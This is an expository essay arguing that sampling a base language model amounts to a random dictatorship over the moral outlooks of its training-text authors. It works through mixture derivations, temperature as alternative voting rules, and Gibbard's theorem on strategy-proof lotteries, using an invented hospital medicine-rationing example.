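# Language model sampling as a random dictatorship over moral outlooks

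## Mixtures of authors and voting rules that use chance

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. It may give different answers when asked the same moral question many times, because it picks its words partly by chance. The text it learns from has many authors, who hold different moral outlooks. A moral outlook is a stable way, shared by some group of authors, of ranking options as morally better or worse. On the random dictatorship reading, each answer to a moral question comes from one outlook, chosen by lot. The name comes from social choice theory, the field that studies how a group can turn many people's preferences into one decision. There, a random dictatorship is a rule that draws one voter by lot and adopts that voter's first choice.

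### How a base model produces text

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional distribution over the next token given the tokens before it, or p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). Tokens are words or fragments of words. A user supplies some opening text, called the context, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. In sampling, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the process. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3, sampling produces "no" in about three runs out of ten. An operator can instead take the most probable token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding, and then "no" never appears. The random dictatorship reading is about sampling, since greedy decoding involves no draw.

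The probabilities come from training. For each token in the training text, the model incurs a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty. Suppose that 100 documents contain the same opening question, and that 70 of them continue with "yes" and 30 with "no". A model that put all its probability on "yes" would incur an infinite penalty on the other 30 documents. The average penalty is smallest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3. So training with this penalty pushes the model to give each answer, including the minority one, a probability close to its frequency.

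*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the term base model for a system that has learned to predict how books, news articles, computer code and forum conversations continue, and has had no further training. Developers then usually carry out post-training, in which they give the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust it so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate. The chat products that most people know have gone through both phases.

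This reading applies mainly to base models. Post-training is meant to produce a predictable voice, and Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that it makes the "personality" behind a model's replies largely independent of context. If they are right, applying a result about base models to an assistant requires further argument.

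### The mixture premise

Training text rarely carries labels for the beliefs, moods or goals of whoever wrote it. One can still suppose that each passage had a writer in some such state, and call that unobserved writer, or type of writer, the latent author. Kang and colleagues write the distribution of human text as a weighted average over latent authors. With a finite list of authors, their formula becomes

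p(u | c) = Σ p(z | c) · p(u | c, z)

where c is the context, u is the continuation, z is the latent author, and the sum runs over all authors. The second factor, p(u | c, z), is the probability that author z would continue c with u. The first, p(z | c), is that author's weight: how likely it is that z is the one writing, given the text so far. A distribution of this form is a mixture. Kang and colleagues also describe it as a procedure in two steps, in which one first samples a possible speaker and then generates what that speaker would write. A real model draws tokens one at a time and contains no separate step for choosing a speaker, but the two procedures give the same probabilities for finished texts.

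The discussion below assumes that a language model samples from a mixture of authors. Kang and colleagues reach this conclusion for an ideal case, with vast, representative training data and fully converged training. Even then, an outlook's weight in the mixture depends on how much text its holders write, and people write very unequal amounts. An outlook whose holders post every day will have more weight than its share of the population.

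Andreas illustrates the premise with an imagined encyclopedia written by three kinds of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has a single author, who writes only what they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles, each ten propositions long, and trained a small neural network to predict them, without labelling them by author. Of the new articles he then sampled from the network, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and 36% only an O-type author. The network's internal state halfway through an article was enough to identify the type of author with 98% accuracy.

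Each sampled article therefore reads as if one of the three types wrote it, but the articles contradict each other. Andreas concludes that the network as a whole does not count as an agent with beliefs about the toy world, although it can imitate agents who have them. The same point applies to moral convictions. A base model could produce a committed utilitarian's answer in one run and a committed Kantian's in the next without having a moral view of its own. However, Andreas notes that some real text comes from automated processes with no author in any useful sense, and real models also contradict themselves within a single document.

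For a latent author to stand in for a moral outlook, the author has to be stable across documents. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes stiffly at work and loosely to friends can still have one persona, provided their values stay consistent. Authors also fall into groups. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), for instance, puts the BBC and the *New York Times* in one cluster because they share beliefs and a manner of writing. A moral outlook is a cluster of this sort, whose members share a ranking of moral options.

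There is some evidence that base models, which are trained only to predict the next token, represent moral distinctions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate internal directions for five kinds of moral concern in such models, across seven model families. This finding concerns moral vocabulary and concepts, and leaves open whether any given answer comes from a single outlook.

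### Profiles, rules and lotteries

The second half of the comparison comes from voting theory. Each voter ranks the same options from best to worst, and the list of everyone's rankings is called a profile. An aggregation rule turns a profile into one choice, one ranking or one lottery.

Three respectable voting rules can pick three different winners from the same ballots. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options, here called p, q and r. Four voters rank them p, q, r; four rank them p, r, q; nine rank them q, r, p; four rank them r, p, q; and two rank them r, q, p. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, r wins with 25 points to 24 for q and 20 for p. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places,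 which is r, and p then beats q by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options head to head. Here the majorities form a cycle, since p beats q by 12 to 11, q beats r by 13 to 10, and r beats p by 15 to 8. The rule discards the narrowest majority, p over q, so q wins.

In the early 1950s the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could avoid such trouble. The rule had to turn every possible profile into a complete ranking without circles. If everyone preferred p to q, the group's ranking had to agree. The group's ranking of p against q also had to depend only on how the voters ranked those two, not on what they thought of r. Arrow proved that with three or more options, only dictatorships meet all these conditions, meaning that one fixed voter's preferences become the group's whatever the others want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* calls this result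 startling. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual practical lesson that a group that wants to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes has to give up the last condition and let opinions about r affect the choice between p and q.

Arrow's rules return a ranking, so they don't involve chance. A rule can instead return a lottery, which gives each option a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied such rules, which he called decision schemes. In his framework, each voter submits a ranking without ties, and the scheme uses those rankings to set each option's probability.

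In a random dictatorship, every voter writes a first choice on a ballot, someone draws one ballot at random, and the group adopts the choice on it. The voter whose ballot is drawn decides alone, as Arrow's dictator would, but nobody knows in advance who that will be. If each voter has one ballot, all have the same chance. The definition also allows unequal chances, as long as they are fixed beforehand, which is equivalent to giving some voters more ballots than others. The chance that an option is chosen is the total chance of drawing a voter who ranks it first, so lower rankings have no effect.

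Researchers have already proposed random dictatorship as a deliberate design for AI systems. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who collects the preferences of many people, draws one person at random and deploys the system that person would like best. They show that, if people's preferences have a certain linear form, a single system can reproduce the average effect of the draw on everyone's welfare. In a base model, if the mixture premise holds, the same rule operates without anyone having chosen it. The latent authors correspond to the voters, and their weights to the number of ballots each has in the draw. Each new sample is a fresh draw, so two people who ask the same question may get answers from different authors.

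### One hundred authors and a scarce medicine

A single example will serve for comparing this rule with others. A hospital has too little of a medicine for all the patients who need it, and must adopt a policy for sharing it out. There are four candidates:

- **x**: give it to the patients with the best chance of recovery.
- **y**: give it to the sickest patients first.
- **z**: give it to those who have waited longest.
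- **k**: score every patient on chance of recovery, severity and waiting time together, and treat those with the highest scores.

The training text has 100 authors, who hold three moral outlooks.

| Outlook | Authors | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | x (best chance) | k (combined score) | y (sickest) | z (longest wait) |
| B | 35 | y (sickest) | k (combined score) | x (best chance) | z (longest wait) |
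| C | 20 | z (longest wait) | k (combined score) | y (sickest) | x (best chance) |

Option k is a compromise that gives some weight to the concerns of each outlook, and all 100 authors rank it second. The numbers and rankings are invented, but the type of choice is realistic. Wojtowicz and colleagues test their methods on people's actual preferences about who should receive a kidney.

Suppose a base model has learned from these authors and someone asks it which policy the hospital should adopt. Assume for simplicity that the question's wording gives no hint about who is answering, so each author has a weight of 1/100, and that each author names their first choice. The model then answers x with probability 0.45 × 1 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.20 × 0, or 45%. The same calculation gives 35% for y, 20% for z and 0% for k. Drawing one of the authors' 100 ballots from a hat gives the same probabilities.

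Some people would welcome a model that behaves this way. Conitzer and colleagues point out that any single answer to a controversial question leaves out considerations on one side, so fairness may count against always giving the same one. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes one aim in the literature on pluralism in AI, which is for a model's answers to divide in the same proportions as the population's, but warns that copying a population's opinions can also amplify its biases. The lottery above meets that aim exactly for the 100 authors. But an author with outlook A, B or C can tell the hospital what it ought to do and give a reason, and none of them believes that the right way to share out the medicine depends on whose ballot is drawn. This raises the question of whether a lottery over outlooks is itself an ethic.

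## Why sampling from a mixture amounts to drawing one author

That question arises only if a base model runs a lottery over outlooks. The argument that it does depends on the claim that drawing tokens one at a time gives the same probabilities as drawing an author first and then sampling the whole text from that author. The proof takes a few lines.

### The derivation

Let Pₐ(t) be the probability that author a writes the text t, and let wₐ be that author's weight in the training text, with all the weights adding up to one. The mixture then gives t the probability P(t) = Σ wₐ · Pₐ(t), where the sum runs over the authors. Now suppose a user supplies a context c, and u is a possible continuation. The probability of u given c is the probability of the two together divided by the probability of c alone. Writing out both sums and regrouping gives the mixture formula again, now with an expression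 for the weights:

P(u | c) = Σ wₐ(c) · Pₐ(u | c), where wₐ(c) = wₐ · Pₐ(c) / P(c).

The new weight wₐ(c), which Kang and colleagues write as p(z | c), is the old weight multiplied by the probability that author a would have written the context, then rescaled so that the weights add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence, which here is the text so far.

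This formula describes drawing an author first. The chain rule of probability connects it to token-by-token sampling. Under that rule, the probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Sampling each token from its conditional distribution therefore amounts to sampling from the distribution over whole texts, as Karan and Du (2025) state for language models in *Reasoning with Sampling*.

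For a mixture, take a continuation of two tokens, u₁ and u₂. The model draws u₁ with probability P(u₁ | c). The weights then change, by the same rule as before, to wₐ(c u₁) = wₐ(c) · Pₐ(u₁ | c) / P(u₁ | c), and the model draws u₂ from the mixture with these new weights. Multiplying the two probabilities gives

P(u₁ | c) · Σ wₐ(c u₁) · Pₐ(u₂ | c u₁) = Σ wₐ(c) · Pₐ(u₁ | c) · Pₐ(u₂ | c u₁).

The factor P(u₁ | c) cancels. The right-hand side is the chance of drawing author a and having that author write both tokens, added up over all authors. The same cancellation occurs with each further token, so the result holds for a text of any length.

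Suppose two outlooks have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the first word of an answer has probability 0.5 under the first outlook and 0.1 under the second. The model produces that word with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. The first outlook contributed 0.30 of the 0.34, so the weights move to about 0.882 and 0.118. Suppose the second word has probability 0.4 under the first outlook and 0.9 under the second. Sampling one word at a time produces both words with probability 0.34 × (0.882 × 0.4 + 0.118 × 0.9) = 0.156. Drawing an outlook first and sampling both words from it gives the same probability, 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.156.

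Each word changes the weights, but sampling favours neither outlook on average. Here the first outlook starts with a weight of 60, which rises to 88 in the 34% of runs that begin with one particular word. In the other 66%, its weight averages about 45, so the average over all runs is still 60. The lottery takes place gradually over a long answer, as words that one outlook would use and the other would avoid bring one weight close to 100. In about 60 runs out of 100, that weight is the first outlook's.

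Andreas describes the same process. A language model, he writes, starts without a commitment to any set of beliefs, and each sampled token adds information about the speaker. His example is the opening "The best evidence that rutabagas are". If the next token is "sentient", a good model has to continue as someone who believes that would, although such people are rare in the training text. He could also choose the author directly in a small network he trained on an imaginary encyclopedia. When he set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles, 89% of the articles it produced were A-type and the rest were O-type.

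*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a chatbot to a player in a game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object at the start, but a chatbot never settles on one. Each answer it gives only narrows the set of objects that fit its answers so far. According to the paper, the character a chatbot plays is undecided in the same way, and no list of characters need exist inside the system.

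*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) gives some evidence of such updating in a trained model. The model wrote replies in three assigned roles. The researchers then fed each reply back to it twice, once with the original role instruction and once with a generic instruction to be a helpful assistant, and recorded the probability it assigned to each token. The opening tokens were much less probable under the generic instruction, and the gap closed over the next several dozen tokens. A gradual shift of weight from the assistant to the role would produce this pattern. But the paper offers the Bayesian reading as speculation, and a system that merely picked up the style of the preceding words would also show a closing gap.

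### Who votes, and with how many ballots

A short appendix to *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) describes pretrained language models as implicitly carrying out a form of random dictatorship. Most of the paper proposes a different voting rule as a basis for post-training. In the appendix's comparison, the voters are the people who contributed to the training data, and the volume of text each of them wrote determines their influence. So a model may already combine many people's preferences before any fine-tuning, though the make-up of the data biases the result, and nobody designed the process to have the properties that voting theorists look for. The appendix covers the idea in one paragraph, without a proof, and several of its terms need careful interpretation.

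In the formula for wₐ(c), the product wₐ · Pₐ(c) measures how often author a writes the context c, so an author's share of the vote on a question is their share of all the times anyone wrote it. Someone who posts about rationing every day gains a large share of the vote on scarce medicine, while thousands of messages about football add nothing. In the hospital example, suppose the 20 authors with outlook C, who favour those who have waited longest, each write ten times as much on the subject as any other author. The ballots then number 45, 35 and 200, and the probability of z, outlook C's first choice, rises from 20% to 71%. A passage that a thousand websites repost also counts a thousand times, unless the developer removes duplicates. Most prompts never occur word for word in the training text, so a real model extrapolates its weights from similar passages, and nobody can find them by counting.

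A random dictatorship can give voters unequal weights, but it takes those weights as given, whereas an author can raise their weight in a language model by writing more. Gibbard's theorem concerns voters who misreport their rankings, so it does not rule out this kind of ballot-stuffing.

The electorate also changes with the prompt, because the weights depend on c. *PICLe* (2024), which writes a model's output as the same kind of mixture over personas, raises a chosen persona's weight by using a prompt that persona would be likely to produce. Ordinary wording can have the same effect by accident. Suppose someone asks the hospital question as "How do we save the most lives with this medicine?", and that authors with outlook A, who favour the best chance of recovery, are four times as likely as the others to put it that way. Multiplying 45 by four and leaving 35 and 20 alone gives outlook A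 about 77% of the vote. Sampling is still a random dictatorship for any fixed prompt, but the person typing has chosen the electorate. A prompt can even reduce it to almost a single voter. Kang and colleagues report that long first-person life stories, or short samples of one person's conversation, can tie a base model to something close to an individual. A few demographic traits don't, since very many different people share them.

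A harder problem is that people write down views they do not hold. Pₐ(u | c) is the probability that author a would write u next, whether or not the author believes it. A historian sets out a doctrine to explain it, and a novelist gives a speech to a villain. Andreas prints a sample from a version of GPT-3 in which a character called Pat wrongly expects a bowling ball to fall faster than a leaf in a vacuum. The narration then corrects Pat, so the passage contains two opinions, only one of which belongs to its implied writer. If authors with outlook B spent a fifth of their answers laying out the case for x, x would rise from 45% to 52% and y would fall from 35% to 28%, although nobody had changed their mind. People also hold convictions they seldom write about. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) note in *Surface Form Competition* that language models capture only what people are likely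 to write, on websites that are easy to collect.

A sincere author also does not always give the same answer. In a random dictatorship each ballot names one first choice, but Pₐ(u | c) is a probability distribution over answers. A torn author might write x seven times out of ten and y the other three. If every author proposed the compromise k in one answer out of twenty, the model would give k 5% of the time, whereas a random dictatorship would never choose it because it is no author's first choice.

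One can keep the equivalence by splitting the torn author into two voters, one with weight 0.7 who wants x and one with weight 0.3 who wants y. Kang and colleagues' formula allows this, because its latent author is a speaker in a particular state of mind. But the voters are then states of mind rather than people with stable outlooks. The split also shows little, because any probabilities over the answers to a single question match a random dictatorship over some invented electorate. A model that answers x 45% of the time behaves like a random draw from 100 voters of whom 45 want x, whatever process produces its answers. The random-dictatorship reading makes a substantive claim only because the outlook behind the verdict is supposed to govern the rest of the text too, including the reasons and the answers to related questions.

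### How long one draw lasts

How much text one draw covers depends on what stays in the context. When two people ask the model the hospital question in separate conversations, the chance that both answers come from the same outlook is 0.45² + 0.35² + 0.20², or about 37%, so most such pairs disagree. If one person asks two related questions in a single conversation, the first answer is part of the context for the second. If that first answer fits only one outlook, the second will come from the same outlook.

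Kang and colleagues discuss this for simulated people. A researcher describes someone by a few traits and runs the model twice, and the two runs add traits that conflict. They argue that the model has made no error, because the researcher has split the people who fit the description into two groups. The remedy is to add each new trait to the context before asking anything else. By the same logic, when researchers survey a base model by asking for a single letter and then clearing the context, each letter is in effect a separate draw of an author, while a whole essay is a single draw.

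The case for a single author is weaker in conversations. Much of the training text, such as forum threads, has several speakers, and the next message may come from someone with a different outlook. The latent "author" of a thread is then a group of people, and drawing one group does not fix a single view for every turn. Base models also drift. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that over long contexts the models may lose track of part of the simulated person's inner state. Andreas quotes a sample that no single author with a consistent memory would have written, in which the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, yet she always made it for them in childhood.

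*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* relays the hypothesis that post-training builds the assistant's character from fragments of many speakers' personas rather than taking it from any one speaker. If so, an assistant could combine one group's views on lying with another group's views on animals, even within a single answer, and "drawing one author" would be the wrong description of how it reaches a moral verdict.

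### Temperature and greedy decoding

Everything so far assumes that the software draws tokens with exactly the probabilities the model assigns. Operators often change those probabilities through a setting called temperature. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes this as raising every probability to the power β, where β is one divided by the temperature, and then dividing each result by their sum. Temperatures below 1 exaggerate the differences between options and temperatures above 1 flatten them, but the order of the options never changes. As the temperature falls towards zero, all the probability moves to the most likely option, which is greedy decoding.

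Suppose the model has to answer the hospital question with a single token that names a policy. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities, so 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 become 0.2025, 0.1225 and 0.04. Dividing by their sum, 0.365, gives about 55%, 34% and 11%.

| Temperature | x (best chance) | y (sickest) | z (longest wait) | Equivalent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 35% | 26% | Chances proportional to the square root of the ballots |
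| 1 | 45% | 35% | 20% | Random dictatorship |
| 0.5 | 55% | 34% | 11% | Chances proportional to the square of the ballots |
| 0.25 | 71% | 26% | 3% | Chances proportional to the fourth power of the ballots |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | Plurality |

In *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, Anshelevich and Postl (2015) analyse the squared rule, which they call "proportional to squares", alongside random dictatorship. They don't discuss language models, but the arithmetic is identical when one token carries the verdict. Under random dictatorship, each of the 100 authors adds one percentage point to the probability of their first choice. Under the squared rule, an author with outlook A adds about 1.2 points and an author with outlook C about half a point, so the ballots no longer count equally. At temperature zero the rule is plurality, under which the option with the most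 first choices always wins. Here that is x, although 55 of the 100 authors have a different first choice.

The match with plurality depends on a single token determining the verdict. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token model in which, over some range, the output becomes more varied as the temperature falls. Suppose, in an invented moral case using their numbers, that 51% of answers open with "It depends" and then divide 51 to 49 between x and y, while the other 49% open with "Clearly" and go on to y 99% of the time. The model gives y in about 73% of runs at temperature 1 and 64% at temperature 0.1, which is closer to an even split. At temperature zero, the software takes the likelier opening, "It depends", then the likelier continuation, and so produces x every time, although x had only about 27% of the original probability. Mattei and Loureiro leave open how often real models behave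 like their toy model.

### Several wordings of one verdict

Unlike a voter, who marks one of a few printed names, a language model spreads its probability over strings of text, and many strings can express the same verdict. At temperature 1, this doesn't change how often each verdict comes up. If the 45 authors who favour x split evenly between three openings, such as "Treat", "Prioritise" and "Choose", each opening has a probability of 15%, and x still comes up in 45% of runs.

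At lower temperatures, x loses its lead even though it has the most authors, because they are split among three openings. Suppose that all 35 authors who favour y begin with "The" and all 20 who favour z begin with "Whoever". The most likely first word is then "The", at 35%, so greedy decoding gives y. Temperature 0.5 squares each opening's probability. The three openings for x have squares of 0.0225 each, for a total of 0.0675, against 0.1225 for y and 0.04 for z. After rescaling, the chances are about 29% for x, 53% for y and 17% for z.

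Voting theorists call near-identical options clones when they sit next to each other in everyone's ranking. Maura-Rivero and colleagues list clone-consistency, under which adding a clone should not change the outcome, among the desirable properties of a voting rule. They also relay an example in which adding "feline" to a choice between "cat" and "dog" should take probability from "cat" and leave "dog" unchanged. Plurality voting fails this test, but a random dictatorship passes it because the people who like cats divide between the two words and the dog-lovers' share stays the same.

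The harm from splitting also depends on whether the operator sharpens single tokens or whole texts. Ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time. Karan and Du prove that raising the probability of every complete text to a power and rescaling gives a different distribution. In their example, the text "ab" has probability 0.40, while "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each. (These add up to 0.90, which does not affect the comparison.) If the first letter is the verdict and the second is the wording, sharpening token by token with a power of 2 adds the probabilities of b's two wordings before squaring, so b beats a by 0.25 to 0.16. Sharpening whole texts squares each probability before adding, so a wins by 0.16 to 0.125. A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), proves that the two methods can produce almost entirely different texts, even when the texts are two tokens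 long. Under whole-text sharpening, an outlook whose holders all repeat one slogan has a large advantage over one whose holders each argue in their own words.

The same splitting can mislead researchers who try to measure a model's weights by looking up the probability of a few fixed answers. Holtzman and colleagues call this effect surface form competition. In one of their examples, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option on the list is "whirlpool bath". A model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list, and this lowers the probability of the listed answer. Their correction divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral lead-in without the question, so that common phrases aren't favored just for being common. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on one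 set of common-sense questions from 61.0% to 66.7%, but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on a set about how everyday scenes continue.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that the competition cannot change which listed answer leads if all unlisted strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two. Suppose a model puts 40% on a standard phrase for x, 33% on one for y, 17% on one for z and the remaining 10% on other wordings. The gap between x and y is 7 points, so y might be ahead if enough of that 10% is on other wordings of y. For comparing moral outlooks, a safer method is to sample many complete answers at temperature 1, sort them by verdict and count them, since every wording then adds to the total for its verdict.

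## What Gibbard proved about voting by lot

Drawing one of the authors' ballots at random is one of many possible voting rules, and Gibbard asked which rules give voters no reason to lie about their rankings. He and Mark Satterthwaite had already proved, independently, that a rule without chance can do this only if it makes one voter a dictator or limits the outcome to two options. In 1977 he turned to rules that use chance, and the ballot draw is important to his answer.

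### Manipulation and expected utility

A voter manipulates a scheme by submitting a false ranking that gets them a lottery they prefer to the one their honest ranking would have produced. A ranking alone doesn't determine which of two lotteries someone prefers. A voter who ranks x above k and k above y might give up k for an even chance of x or y, depending on how strongly they prefer x to k and k to y. Gibbard therefore gives each voter a utility scale, which assigns higher numbers to options the voter ranks higher. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of each option's probability times its utility, and voters prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility.

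A scheme is strategy-proof if no voter can gain by lying, whatever the others submit and whatever utility scale the voter has. This is demanding, because a scheme fails if even one conceivable voter with unusual tastes could gain by lying.

Plurality, which greedy decoding follows when the verdict is a single token, is not strategyproof. In the hospital example, x wins with 45 ballots. The 20 authors with outlook C rank x last, and if they all named y instead of z, y would win with 55. In a closer race, one author could change the result alone. The squared rule, which corresponds to temperature 0.5, is not strategyproof either. An author with outlook C might have utilities of 1 for z, 0.95 for k, 0.9 for y and 0 for x. This author's expected utility would be about 0.412 with an honest ballot and about 0.415 with a ballot for y.

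### Three schemes that nobody can manipulate

One of Gibbard's three examples of a strategy-proof scheme is the ballot draw, the random dictatorship already described. A voter's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and in that case the voter does best by having written their true first choice.

In the pair draw, the organisers put the names of the options in a hat, draw two, and settle between them by majority vote. Lying can change the result only by swinging a drawn pair towards the option the voter likes less. In the third scheme, a coin toss decides which of the other two to use. For the 100 authors, the three schemes give these lotteries:

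| Scheme | x (best chance) | y (sickest) | z (longest wait) | k (combined score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot draw | 45% | 35% | 20% | 0% |
| Pair draw | 17% | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| Coin toss between them | 31% | 34% | 10% | 25% |

The pair draw favours k because k is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in pairwise majority votes. It beats x by 55 to 45, y by 65 to 35 and z by 80 to 20, so it wins whenever it is drawn, which happens for three of the six possible pairs. But the pair draw can also produce absurd results. If we add two policies that everyone ranks below the other four, such as selling the medicine abroad and throwing it away, there are 15 possible pairs. One of those pairs contains both new policies, so there is a 1 in 15 chance that the hospital has to adopt one of the two.

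Gibbard's main theorem is that every strategy-proof scheme is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple schemes. A scheme is unilateral if only one voter's ballot can affect the outcome, and duple if only two fixed options can ever win. The ballot draw mixes 100 unilateral schemes, and the pair draw mixes six duple ones. The theorem rules out a strategy-proof scheme that picks the best options by some sensible method and uses chance only to break ties.

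A unilateral scheme need not always pick its ruler's first choice. Suppose every author in the training text named their first choice in seven answers out of ten and their second choice in the other three. The base model would then give k a 30% chance, and its lottery would still be strategy-proof. But an option that all 100 authors thought best would be chosen only 70% of the time.

### Why lying never pays, and why compromise gets nothing

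The proof examines how a scheme's probabilities change when one voter edits their ballot. Gibbard calls a scheme localized if, for every k, rearranging a ballot without changing which options are in its top k leaves the total probability of those k options the same. So when a voter swaps two neighbouring options, probability can move only between those two. A scheme is nonperverse if moving an option up a ballot never lowers its probability. Gibbard shows that a scheme is strategy-proof exactly when it is both localized and nonperverse.

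Suppose a scheme is not localized, and an author who truly ranks x, k, y, z can raise the combined chance of x and k from 50% to 60% by writing k first. If the author cares a great deal about getting x or k and hardly at all about which, the author gains by lying. Now suppose a scheme is localized but perverse, so that moving y up one place lowers y's chance. The option that y overtakes gains what y loses, so an author who prefers that option gains by pretending to prefer y.

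For the converse, Gibbard notes that any false ballot can be built from the true one by a series of swaps, each lifting an option over one the voter likes better. In a localized and nonperverse scheme, each swap can only move probability from the better option to the worse one, so the voter is no better off.

An example with two authors and three options, x, y and k, shows how restrictive these conditions are. Assume that the scheme is strategy-proof and ex post efficient, which means that it never chooses an option that everyone ranks below some other option. Let the first author rank x, y, k and the second y, x, k. Both prefer x to k, so k gets no probability. If x has probability p, then y has probability 1 − p.

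- If only the first author moves k up to second place, k swaps with y, so x keeps p. Both authors still prefer x to k, so k gets nothing and y keeps 1 − p.
- If only the second author moves k up to second place, k swaps with x, so y keeps 1 − p. Both authors still prefer y to k, so k gets nothing and x keeps p.
- If both authors move k up, the ballots read x, k, y and y, k, x. Efficiency no longer excludes k, since neither x nor y is better than k for both authors. But the first author's swap cannot have changed x's probability, and the second author's swap cannot have changed y's. So x still has p, y still has 1 − p, and nothing remains for k.

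Each author now ranks the compromise, k, second, and it has no chance of winning. The value of p also stays the same when the authors' favourites change. If the first author swaps x and k, the ballots become k, x, y and y, k, x. The swap leaves y with 1 − p, and x gets nothing because both authors prefer k to it. So k, the first author's new favourite, gets p. Repeating such swaps covers every pair of first choices and shows that the scheme is a draw that picks the first author's ballot with probability p and the second's with probability 1 − p.

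The general theorem doesn't assume efficiency and needs a longer argument. For each voter and option, Gibbard finds the smallest effect that the voter's ranking of the option can have on the option's probability, however the others vote. Each voter's minimum effects form a unilateral scheme. He subtracts these schemes and a part that no ballot affects, then shows that the remainder depends only on comparisons between pairs of options, so it splits into duple schemes. Nonperversity, which the two-author case did not need, ensures that no piece has a negative probability.

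### Efficiency before and after the draw

Gibbard's first corollary, which he credits to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein, is that with at least three options, any strategy-proof scheme that is ex post efficient is a random dictatorship, meaning a mixture of dictatorships. Duple schemes are not ex post efficient, because voters may all prefer some third option to both members of the pair. The result fails with only two options, since majority voting is then strategy-proof and efficient.

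Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005) note in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* that Gibbard's result still holds if ex post efficiency is weakened to require only that an option wins for certain when everyone ranks it first. Sampling a one-token verdict meets that condition at every temperature in the earlier table, so by Gibbard's result temperature 1 is the only setting there that gives a strategy-proof rule.

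Ex post efficiency concerns the option that wins. A lottery is ex ante efficient if, before the draw, no other lottery is better for everyone. The ballot draw can fail this test badly. Suppose every author gives a utility of 1 to their first choice, 0.8 to their second, 0.1 to their third and 0 to their last.

| Outlook | Expected utility of the ballot draw | Utility of k for certain |
|---|---|---|
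| A | 0.45 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.485 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.35 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.395 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.20 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.235 | 0.8 |

Before the draw, all 100 authors would trade their ballots for k. After it, the author whose ballot was drawn has their first choice and would refuse the trade, so the ballot draw is still ex post efficient.

Gibbard's second corollary generalises the example. With at least three options, a strategy-proof scheme that is always ex ante efficient must be a dictatorship by one fixed voter. To prove it, he takes any random dictatorship that gives more than one voter a chance and picks a voter whose chance is, say, 30%. He supposes that the other voters all share a different first choice, and that everyone, including the chosen voter, has the same second choice. The draw is worth 0.3 to the chosen voter and 0.7 to each of the others. If the chosen voter values the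 shared second choice at more than 0.3 and the others value it at more than 0.7, everyone prefers it to the draw.

The loss depends on the utility of second place. Taking one percentage point of probability from each of x, y and z lowers every outlook's expected utility by 0.011, because each loses a point from its first choice and another from its third. Moving those three points to k adds 0.03 times the utility of second place. The exchange therefore benefits all three outlooks if that utility is above about 0.37, and below that figure no other lottery is better for all of them. More generally, Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015) state in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* that when ballots have no ties, no other lottery is at least as good as the ballot draw for everyone, and better for someone, on every utility scale that fits the rankings.

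Moral writing often conveys how strongly an author prefers each option, as when it calls one policy monstrous and another merely second best. Even if a voting scheme uses voters' full utility scales, random dictatorships are the only strategy-proof schemes that choose an option everyone ranks first. Aanund Hylland proved this theorem, and Dutta and colleagues give a new proof. The result depends on voters being able to report arbitrarily small differences in utility. If every difference must exceed some fixed size, other schemes exist, but Dutta and colleagues show that they approach random dictatorship as that size shrinks towards zero.

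### Is a random dictatorship a bad rule?

Gibbard introduces the ballot draw as an "unattractive" example and calls every mixture of unilateral and duple schemes "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions". He treats this as obvious and offers little argument. Dutta and colleagues give an example with 1,000 voters and 1,001 options. Each voter has a different favourite, and all of them rank the remaining option second. A random dictatorship never chooses that option and always leaves 999 of the 1,000 voters without their first choice.

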